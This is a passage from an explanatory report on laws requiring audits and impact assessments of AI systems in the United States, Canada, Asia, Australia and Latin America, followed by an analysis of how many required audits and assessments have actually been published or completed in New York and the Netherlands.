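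California's SB 813 creates a category of officially designated "independent verification organizations". The state's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for designation by 1 January 2028, including technical expertise and the management of conflicts of interest. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system. The organisations will report each year on their own methods and funding, but not on their findings about particular systems.

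AB 1405 regulates auditors, and all the duties in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) fall on them or the state. The Government Operations Agency must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not examine their own work, and anyone who held a responsible role in the audited area at the company during the previous 12 months may not take part. Auditors must also list anything they could not examine, including gaps in their access. Such a list would have helped readers of past audits, but the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it.

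Both laws allow the audited company to pay for the audit. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, while AB 1405 allows "reasonable compensation". Under the definitions used here, an audit that a company commissions from a designated body will still be a second-party assessment. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars the individuals involved from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

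SB 813 may give companies a reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the bill treats an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. BSA, a software industry group, opposed the bill partly because it thought this could turn voluntary audits into an expectation.

### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first American law to require an outside audit of hiring tools, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later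 one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

The auditor compares outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, so the results for Black women appear separately. The audit does not cover age or disability. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios based on very few people but hides how the tool treats small groups.

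For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the impact ratio as in the earlier example. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all candidates. This required calculation can miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers and all of them are men.

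Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with the law, although it may have given rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. The law also doesn't require an auditor to check whether the scores predict how well people do the job.

Under the city's rules, an auditor can't have helped to develop, use or distribute the tool, and can't be an employee of the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can still hire and pay the auditor, which makes a typical audit second-party, despite the word "independent" in the law.

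The definition of a covered tool excludes many more systems. The law covers software that issues a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, which the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules interpret this phrase narrowly, to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

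| | Weight of tool's score | Weight of interview | Weight of experience | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| Employer B | 30% | 35% | 35% | No, unless the score overrules the rest |

The tool could have the same bias at both employers, and its score could decide many close cases at employer B. Few recruiters give each factor an explicit percentage, so an employer can often argue that the score was not the factor that counted most. No official has to approve that conclusion in advance.

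The law covers only hiring and promotion, so it does not apply to tools that set pay, assign shifts or choose whom to dismiss. It protects people who have applied for a particular job, which excludes software that decides who sees an advertisement or whom a recruiter contacts. A program that summarises CVs without giving a score or recommendation may also fall outside the law, even though its summaries may influence the recruiter as much as a score would. Official audits have examined whether covered employers comply.

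### Federal agencies

The federal government's rules for its own AI resemble Canada's in purpose but have no scoring system. They are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 to replace a 2024 memorandum. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses presumed to be high-impact, including many in policing, health care and public benefits, but an agency can decide that a listed use does not meet the definition. The agency might argue, for example, that a fraud detector only suggests cases to investigators, who then reach their own conclusions.

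Before using a high-impact system, the agency must test it under conditions like those in which it will operate. If the vendor won't share the model or data, the agency can test the outputs instead. It must also write an impact assessment that covers:

- the purpose and expected benefit;
- the quality of the data and whether the model suits the task;
- the possible effects on people, including their privacy and civil rights;
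- the costs, and when the agency will reassess the system;
- the findings of a reviewer inside the agency who did not help to develop the system;
- an official's acceptance of the remaining risk.

Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, maintain human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply these practices to systems already in use, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. National security systems are exempt, and small, temporary pilots can be exempt too.

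This is a first-party assessment because the reviewer is internal, though the review adds a check that a project team working alone wouldn't have. Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses but don't have to publish the assessments.

An agency's chief AI officer can also waive any of the requirements for a particular system. To do so, the officer must find in writing that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The agency reports each waiver to OMB and publishes a summary.

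OMB can revise or withdraw the current memorandum without the vote in Congress that changing a statute would require, and the 2024 version lasted barely a year.

### Frontier developers

Three states regulate the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, often called frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the template for the other two. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. These risks include a model helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties or, according to a California Assembly analysis, evading its developer's control.

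California's *SB 53* does not require an outside assessment. The developer's framework must explain how it approaches using third parties to assess risks and safeguards. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could say so and still comply. In 2024, legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

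New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, will apply from January 2027. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), both laws rely on developers to assess their own risks and disclose what they do.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar, except that Illinois requires audits. The Illinois law applies from January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each large developer will then have to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists provisions on the auditor's access and on publishing the results.

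Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say that developers must retain the auditor. The company therefore picks its own auditor, as in the EU's platform audits. The audit covers compliance with the developer's own safety framework, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could receive a good report.

None of the three laws covers what happens when an employer or a benefits office uses a product built on such a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law reserves AI regulation to the state, which could prevent cities such as Chicago from filling this gap with a bias audit like New York City's.

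### Congress and the fight over state laws

Congress has so far neither replaced this patchwork with national duties nor stopped states from imposing their own. A new version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, introduced in June 2025, would require larger companies to assess automated systems that make critical decisions and to send yearly summaries to the Federal Trade Commission. They would have to consult people inside and outside the company where possible. They could use an independent audit to do so, but the bill doesn't require one.

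In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something closer to third-party assessment. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The government would choose the evaluators. Like the Illinois law, the bill targets severe dangers. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

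In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* found growing support for independent assessment among policymakers, companies and advocates. When Governor Newsom signed California's laws that month, he was still asking the federal government for national rules.

Attempts to override state law have come closer to success. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders then tried and failed to add similar language to the annual defence bill.

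In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's law by name and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. But a lawsuit can have an effect before any ruling. The federal government moved to join xAI's case in Colorado in the spring of 2026, and by mid-May the state had dropped its requirement for yearly impact assessments. Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the repeal was probably a response to this pressure, although Polis had wanted to change the law since the day he signed it.

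## What the law requires in Canada, Asia, Australia and Latin America

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the source of the scored questionnaire described earlier, has bound federal departments since April 2020. The Treasury Board, a committee of the federal cabinet, issued it as an internal government rule, not a statute. It does not apply to banks, private employers or provincial governments.

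### Canada's federal departments

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the agency's founding statute, or bodies that answer to Parliament, such as the Auditor General. National security systems are also exempt, although the government asks departments to comply as far as secrecy allows.

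Within those institutions, the directive has a broader scope than most American rules. It applies whenever software makes or supports a decision that could affect someone's legal rights or interests, even if an officer makes the final decision. It covers a program that only summarises a client's file for the officer and a tool that screens CVs for a public service job, both of which New York City's law might not cover. It also covers pilots whose results affect real clients. It does not cover software that applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

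A department must assess a system before launch, publish the results and, from Level II up, obtain an expert review. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The directive sets no fixed interval, so each department picks its own timetable. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases, work in a fast-changing environment or score at Level III or IV.

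Systems that departments built or bought before April 2020 are exempt until somebody significantly modifies them. Using an old system on a new group of clients would end the exemption, but a security patch or retraining that leaves the system working much as before would not. The department itself decides, at least initially, whether a modification is significant.

The expert reviewer normally needs at least five years' relevant experience, but can be an official from another part of government or a paid vendor. The 2023 text of the directive let a department skip the review if it published the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal, though the journal's referees might never see how the department used the system.

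The directive also requires a department that buys proprietary software to keep the government's right to test the software and to let outside parties audit it. A clause like that could have helped Michigan's auditor general, who struggled to get usable records from a vendor. A department that breaks the directive faces whatever measures the Treasury Board considers appropriate under the law on public finances, so enforcement also stays inside the government.

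### Canadian companies

Canada's Bill C-27, introduced in 2022, would have required companies to assess risks and mitigate bias in high-impact AI, according to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law*. The bill lapsed, and its successor, Bill C-36, drops the AI rules and deals only with privacy.

Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) describes two cases in which the new bill would require a company to do a privacy impact assessment, which are when it wants to use personal data without consent by claiming a "legitimate interest" and when it sends personal data outside Canada. Neither requirement depends on how much the system could affect people. A lender that scores loan applicants with their consent on servers in Toronto would not need an assessment, but if it ran the same model on servers in Ohio, it would have to assess the transfer. In both cases, applicants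 could ask for an explanation and put their case to an employee able to review the decision.

Canada's Bill C-36 is not yet law. The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) lists it at second reading, and Morin (2026), in *Le projet de loi C-36 à l'étude*, reported on 1 December that members of parliament were starting to study it. The Bloc Québécois supports the bill in principle but objects that the privacy commissioner would answer only to the government. This matters for assessments because the new regulator, whose members the cabinet would appoint, could demand to see those that rest on a legitimate interest. A separate bill must create the regulator before the privacy rules can start.

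Québec's privacy law already requires more. Companies must do their own assessment of any project to buy, build or overhaul an information system that handles personal data, and of any transfer of such data out of the province.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (Eichen, *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*). It covers activity abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users (Future of Privacy Forum, *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*), so it could apply to an American vendor of hiring software.

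The Act singles out "high-impact" AI, which Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes as AI that significantly affects human life, safety or fundamental rights. Its uses include hiring and loan screening. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, also lists assessing school pupils and checking whether someone qualifies for a public service.

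Article 35 encourages impact assessments but does not require them. According to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, businesses that build high-impact AI into their products or services "must endeavor" to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights beforehand. Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* translates the same phrase as "must make efforts". A vendor that considered an assessment and decided it lacked the staff could plausibly say it had complied. According to ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law*, the Act uses the same wording for outside inspection and certification, which providers should only "endeavour" to obtain. Other provisions are firmer, including those on human supervision of high-impact AI and on keeping safety records.

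The incentive comes from public procurement. A government body that wants a product using high-impact AI must give priority to one that has been through an impact assessment. This could matter a good deal to a company selling to ministries but very little to one selling to private employers. An amendment in force since 21 July 2026 has public institutions consider AI products and services first, as reported in Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), which may enlarge the public-sector market.

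Many companies are still unsure whether they fall into the Act's stricter category, high-impact AI. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reported that confusion over the test for this category persisted and that the government's support desk had received 461 online queries by September, 212 of them about transparency duties. In November, 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported criticism that the law leaves unclear who owes which duties. Article 35 has the same problem, since its wording fits the vendor of a hiring tool better than an employer that only uses one to rank its own applicants.

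South Korea's science ministry planned a guideline on impact assessments, along with a possible grace period, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A guideline can make the assessments more consistent, but it can't compel a company to carry one out.

### China

China requires assessments, and the state checks some of them. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Most chatbots fit that description. In practice, the company needs clearance from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before it launches the service. The measures do not cover AI that a company uses only internally, so an employer's own hiring tool is exempt.

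The company can do the security assessment itself or hire someone to do it. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document, later developed into a national standard, that set out how to do the assessment. Assessors check answers to at least 1,000 questions from a test bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The risks include threats to state power and the socialist system, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights.

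An overall pass mark, like the one in the Canadian score, can hide a serious failure. If the assessors spread 1,000 questions evenly over 31 risks, each risk would get about 32. A chatbot could give an unacceptable answer to every question about one risk, such as age discrimination, and still score about 97%.

China's regulator doesn't sell the chatbot, and the developer neither appoints nor pays it, so in these respects it is more independent than an auditor the developer hires. But the Chinese state has its own interest in what chatbots say about it, and its officials choose the criteria. They may reject a model for an accurate answer about a political scandal and pass one that gives poor medical advice. When a police force uses the system, the state is assessing a system it uses itself. The regulator publishes lists of the services it has cleared but not the assessments, so outsiders can't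 check its judgement.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is more relevant to systems that make decisions about individuals. Article 55 requires companies and state bodies to carry out an impact assessment before they use personal data for automated decisions, handle sensitive data, send personal data abroad or do anything else with it that has a major effect on people. They must assess whether the processing is lawful and necessary, how it could affect people, and whether the safeguards are proportionate to the risk. They must keep the report for at least three years but need not publish it or involve an outsider.

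Organisations have a separate duty to audit their compliance with the privacy law, and detailed rules for these audits have applied since May 2025. Those holding data on more than ten million people must carry out an audit, or hire someone to do it, at least every two years. The regulator can order an audit by an outside firm if it finds serious risks or a major leak.

### Australia

Australia, like Canada, binds its own agencies through a policy rather than a statute. The second version of the federal Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government took effect in December 2025 and made impact assessments mandatory for certain uses. These include AI that materially influences administrative decisions and AI that interacts directly with the public without a human checking the output. The government is phasing in the requirement and has given agencies more time for systems they already use.

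Australia's Digital Transformation Agency runs the government's AI policy and supplies the assessment tool. Staff first rate a short list of risks. If all of them are low, they can stop there; otherwise they must complete the full assessment, and senior managers become involved if the rating is high. The team that wants to use the system makes the first ratings, so it effectively decides whether a full assessment is needed. The policy does not require an outside reviewer. Agencies must publish a general statement about how they use AI, but not the individual assessments. The policy exempts defence and the intelligence agencies.

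Companies have no equivalent duty. In 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including conformity assessments by the developer, a third party or a regulator. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead.

### Brazil

Brazil's bill 2338/2023 comes closest to the European model. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up. If the Chamber changes the text, the bill has to return to the Senate. The Senate's version delays most duties until about two years after the law is published, so nobody has to carry out an assessment under it in December 2026.

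The Senate's text would require developers or deployers of high-risk systems, depending on their role in the supply chain, to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants. The conclusions, excluding trade secrets, would be public, which is more disclosure than the EU requires of private companies. The original 2023 bill had stronger rules on independence. It required assessors to have "functional independence" and required the regulator to decide when they had to come from outside the supplier.

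Brazil's existing data protection law lets the privacy authority demand an impact report from an organisation that processes personal data, but it does not impose a general duty to write one before introducing an AI system.

### India

India has no statute that requires AI impact assessments, and the government's AI guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does create duties for "significant data fiduciaries", organisations that the government designates based on factors such as the amount and sensitivity of the data they hold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) places these duties in section 10 of the Act and rule 13 of the 2025 rules.

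Every 12 months, each designated organisation will have to complete a data protection impact assessment and an audit, and the Data Protection Board will receive the significant findings. The organisation must also check that its technical measures, including algorithmic software, are unlikely to put people's rights at risk. This check could cover a recommendation system or a credit model. As published in November 2025, the rules gave organisations until May 2027 to prepare.

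The Act calls for an "independent data auditor", but the organisation appoints the auditor, which makes the audit second-party. An employer with a few thousand applicants is unlikely to be designated, even if its hiring tool works badly. The central government can also exempt state bodies from the Act on grounds such as security and public order.

### Whom the rules bind

| Rule | Who must assess | Binding? | Outsider involved? | Published? | Status in December 2026 |
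|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Yes | Reviewer from Level II up, chosen by the department; can be an official | Assessment, and review or summary | In force |
| Canada's Bill C-36 | Companies, in two situations | Would be | Not required | Not required | Before Parliament |
| South Korea, Article 35 | Businesses offering high-impact AI | No, they must only "endeavour" | Not required | Not required | In force |
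| China's generative AI measures | Providers of public services that could shape opinion | Yes | The regulator | List of cleared services only | In force |
| China's privacy law, Article 55 | Companies and state bodies | Yes | Not required | No | In force |
| Australia's AI policy | Federal agencies | Yes | Not required | Not required | In force, with the duty phased in |
| Brazil's bill 2338/2023 | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Would be | Not generally | Conclusions | No duties yet |
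| India's data protection rules | Designated large data holders | Yes | Auditor appointed by the organisation | No | From May 2027 under the 2025 rules |

Canada, Australia and the American federal government require AI assessments from their own agencies but not from companies. South Korea asks companies to try to carry them out. This supports the view that governments bind themselves more readily than they bind business, but only for rules specifically about AI. China binds companies directly, Brazil's bill would too, and privacy laws bind companies almost everywhere. India's privacy law could bind a large company while exempting a ministry.

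Independent assessors are more consistently absent from these rules. Canada requires a reviewer and India an auditor, but in both cases the organisation under review chooses that person. Of the rules in the table, only China's generative AI measures routinely require a system to be examined by someone its developer did not choose, and that examiner works for the state.

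## Counts from public registers and official audits

Working out what share of AI systems lack an assessment requires knowing how many are in use and how many of those have been assessed. Few governments know the first number, and many organisations don't have to publish the documents that would supply the second. Researchers and official auditors have still produced partial counts, most thoroughly for New York City and the Dutch government. Some count employers and others count tools or documents, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

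### Audits posted by New York employers

New York City is a good place to count bias audits because its hiring law makes employers post them online. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for these audits and for the notices that employers must give applicants. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then discarded documents that the students had mistaken for audits or notices. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

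| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a job open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without one | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

For this study, Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives 14 audits and 12 notices among 267 employers, while the paper's abstract gives 18 and 13 among 391. Both are correct, since the smaller figures cover only employers that had a job open in the city when the students looked. The smaller figures are better for judging compliance, because an employer with no jobs in the city may have nothing to post. Neither set counts tools. Some of the 18 employers had posted the same report as their vendor, and the researchers found only 13 different reports.

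The sample was not typical of the city's employers. The researchers drew it from a list of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, popular providers of internships, and employers from their own pilot study, so most of the jobs were professional. A restaurant chain or warehouse might use different tools. The pilot had collected published audits, so including its employers probably raised the share of employers with an audit.

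The 5% is not a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 267 employers used a tool that the law covers. The rate could be almost anything:

| If this share of the 267 used a covered tool | Employers owing an audit | Share of those with a posted audit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 267 | 5% |
| 50% | 134 | 10% |
| 20% | 53 | 26% |
| 10% | 27 | 52% |

Even this table is based on the assumption that the law required the audits that all 14 employers posted. At least one employer in the study argued, in a long disclaimer published with its audit, that the law did not apply to its tool.

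### Why a missing document proves little

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no document and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit and kept it private, sent its notice to applicants by email or post, or put the documents where hardly anyone would find them.

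The study found evidence for several of these. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Some employers had an audit but withheld it. One had taken down its report before the search began, and an archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The researchers do not know why the employer removed the report, and it may have stopped using the tool in the city. In interviews for a companion study, several auditing firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

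Missing audits also make the published ones hard to interpret. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet people in the auditing industry said in the companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. If employers mainly post good results, a count of published audits understates how many tools auditors have examined, and the published results make the tools look fairer than they are.

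The count had not risen much a year later. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) put the number of companies with audits at around 25 in September 2024 and reported no enforcement action by the city. It also found that some employers had become wary of using the tools. An employer that drops its tool no longer needs an audit, so the count could be low partly because the law discouraged use. The city keeps no central collection of audits that would help to show whether it did.

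### The city's own checks

An official investigator could ask an employer to demonstrate its tool, which the students could not do. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, rarely used such methods. The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025.

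DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one case of non-compliance when it checked 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had relevant expertise.

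Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. One employer may account for several of them, so the number of companies involved may be fewer than 17. Nobody has confirmed the violations, because the department declined to investigate them all fully, though it may look at some.

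The 32 companies were also the easiest to find. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that advises employers, explain that the names came from lists of companies with published audits made by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The Comptroller's result is therefore good evidence that a posted audit may not meet the law's requirements, but it can't show how many employers failed to post a required audit.

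For those employers the department relied on complaints, which were very rare. It told the Comptroller that it did so because of limited resources, and that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But when the Comptroller's staff rang the city's 311 hotline posing as complainants, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also cannot find out how much weight an employer gave to a tool's score. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence of compliance.

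Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and another in part, and promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations where appropriate. It refused to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to study why there were so few complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained funding and staff, and predicts that its enforcement in general will become more aggressive. If the department applies that approach to hiring tools, it could start by asking employers that have posted nothing which tools they use.

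### AI in New York's public agencies

The state comptroller audited New York City's use of AI from January 2019 to November 2022, looking closely at the police, the education department, the buildings department and the child welfare agency. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reports that city agencies told City Hall about 23 algorithmic tools in 2020, but only 16 appeared in the public report. The public report therefore omitted at least 30% of the tools the city knew about.

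Other tools were missing from City Hall's list. The education department did not report Teach to One 360, which uses AI to write personalised lesson plans. Agencies could leave out tools they were piloting, although a pilot can affect real pupils or claimants. The buildings department said it used no AI itself but let approved façade inspectors use it. It didn't consider itself responsible for overseeing those tools and kept no records of them.

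The audit also found an assessment that may have had no influence. The police said that NIST, the federal standards institute, had evaluated their face recognition tool, but the Comptroller's staff found no evidence that the police had reviewed the evaluation or decided how accurate the tool had to be. A researcher counting documents could mark the tool as assessed by an outside body even if nobody had judged whether it was accurate enough for police work in New York.

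In August 2026 the Comptroller published a follow-up, based on the situation in April. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from 2023 and was still developing its process for assessing risk, and that agencies still disagreed about what counts as AI. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, the city still has no complete inventory of its AI tools. Agencies decide for themselves what to report, and some risk assessments are voluntary.

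The city replied that its annual report in March 2026 listed a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are using more AI, reporting more of what they already had, or both. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to evaluate the risks of agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. The city council wanted it in place by June 2026. By late summer the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing further about the office's work.

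The Comptroller found similar problems in the state government. Government Technology describes an audit of the state agencies for older people, prisons, motor vehicles and transport, covering January 2019 to November 2024. None of the four had regularly audited its AI systems for accuracy, bias or reliability, according to *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* by BABL AI, which sells such audits. The motor vehicles department had internal rules for AI but exempted its face recognition system from them, and the office for older people was unsure whether the state's AI policy covered a companion device it gave to seniors. Four agencies are too few to support an estimate for the whole state, but the face recognition system and the companion device show how an agency can leave a system off its list without intending to hide it.

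### The Dutch government's count

The most complete national count comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit, the independent body that audits the Dutch central government. In 2024 it asked 70 government organisations, chosen for their effect on citizens and businesses, to list every AI system that they used, had used or had tried out in the previous five years. All of them replied, and they listed 433 systems:

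- 120 in use;
- 167 running as experiments;
- 141 already stopped;
- 5 of unknown status.

The headline finding needs care. Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the official English summary, reports that organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half their AI systems. It also gives the total of 433, so a reader could easily connect the two. The full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), shows that the share refers to the 287 systems in use or on trial:

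| Had the organisation documented a weighing of the risks? | Systems | Share of the 287 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 132 | 46% |
| No | 81 | 28% |
| It did not know | 74 | 26% |

The "more than half" figure therefore combines systems that had no assessment with systems whose owners were unsure. If an organisation can't find out whether it has assessed a system, the problem may be poor record-keeping rather than a missing assessment.

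The table doesn't separate the 120 working systems from the 167 experiments. The 155 systems without a confirmed assessment could therefore all be experiments, or they could include all 120 working systems. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Several organisations said they would assess a system only when they started using it, which suggests that experiments make up a disproportionate share of the 155. Experiments can still affect people, though, for example if officials test a fraud model on real claims.

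The organisations themselves rated only 30 of the 287 systems as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and a third of those, about ten, had no risk assessment. Organisations had a reason to choose a lower rating, which would spare them the Act's strict requirements. One organisation quoted by van Noordt (2024) had provisionally rated its simpler tools "minimal" and expected to change some ratings when it classified its systems properly. If organisations had underrated some dangerous systems, the number of unassessed high-risk systems would be higher than ten.

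The count of completed assessments may be too high. Most were privacy assessments, which may not cover, for example, whether a tool works equally well for everyone. Others were quick scans, security reviews or business cases. The Court of Audit accepted the organisations' answers without checking whether the documents existed or how good they were, and the organisations may have done all the assessments themselves. The survey also left out military and national security systems, as well as chatbots that civil servants used on their own initiative. One organisation worried that suppliers were adding AI to ordinary software without its knowledge, and it could not have listed any such systems.

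In the same survey, organisations did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use (35%) were meeting expectations. Some had never set a goal to measure the system against.

### Growth of the Dutch register

The Netherlands also has a public register of government algorithms, which in 2024 contained only 22 (5%) of the 433 systems in the survey. Organisations did not have to register every system, and many were experiments or had already stopped, so most of the omissions broke no rule. But the register was far from a complete list of government AI.

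The register has since grown to 675 algorithms on 1 January 2025 and 1,000 by September, according to the interior ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). This total can't be compared with the 433 systems because the register also includes local government algorithms and simple rule-based algorithms that are not AI. The growth is a sign of better disclosure, but it doesn't update the Court of Audit's figures on risk assessment.

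In the letter, the minister responsible rejected, for the time being, a legal duty to register. Ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. The minister also asked the government's audit service to check whether the entries were complete and of good quality. To test completeness, the auditors would have to look for unregistered systems, for example by searching purchasing records or interviewing staff.

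### Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom

Canada's federal AI register launched in November 2025 with more than 400 systems at 42 institutions. Departments had by then published far fewer of the scored assessments described earlier. In April 2024, a database compiled by Joanna Redden of Western University listed 303 automated tools in Canadian government, while the official portal held 18 assessments.

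Dividing 18 by 303 gives 6%, but that isn't the share of required assessments that departments had completed, because some of the 303 tools probably fell outside the Canadian directive or were old enough to be exempt. A tool that transcribes meetings, for example, would count toward the 303 without creating any duty to publish. To measure the gap, someone would have to decide which of the listed tools the directive covers.

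American federal inventories can record that an AI system has had no impact assessment, which a website search can't establish. In December 2024, 37 agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI and classified 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. For those uses, the reporting form included a question about whether the agency had completed an impact assessment, was still working on one, or had waived the requirement. Waivers need to be counted separately, because a waiver means that an official decided to go without an assessment, whereas a blank could mean that nobody thought about it.

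Agencies report these answers themselves. They also decide which uses belong in the strict category, and so control the denominator of their completion rate. Suppose an agency has 100 uses in that category and has assessed 60. If it decides that 20 of the unassessed uses don't belong there, its completion rate rises from 60% to 75% without any new assessment. The 2025 memorandum replaced the old category with "high-impact" AI, so later changes in the totals may reflect the new definition as well as any change in what agencies do.

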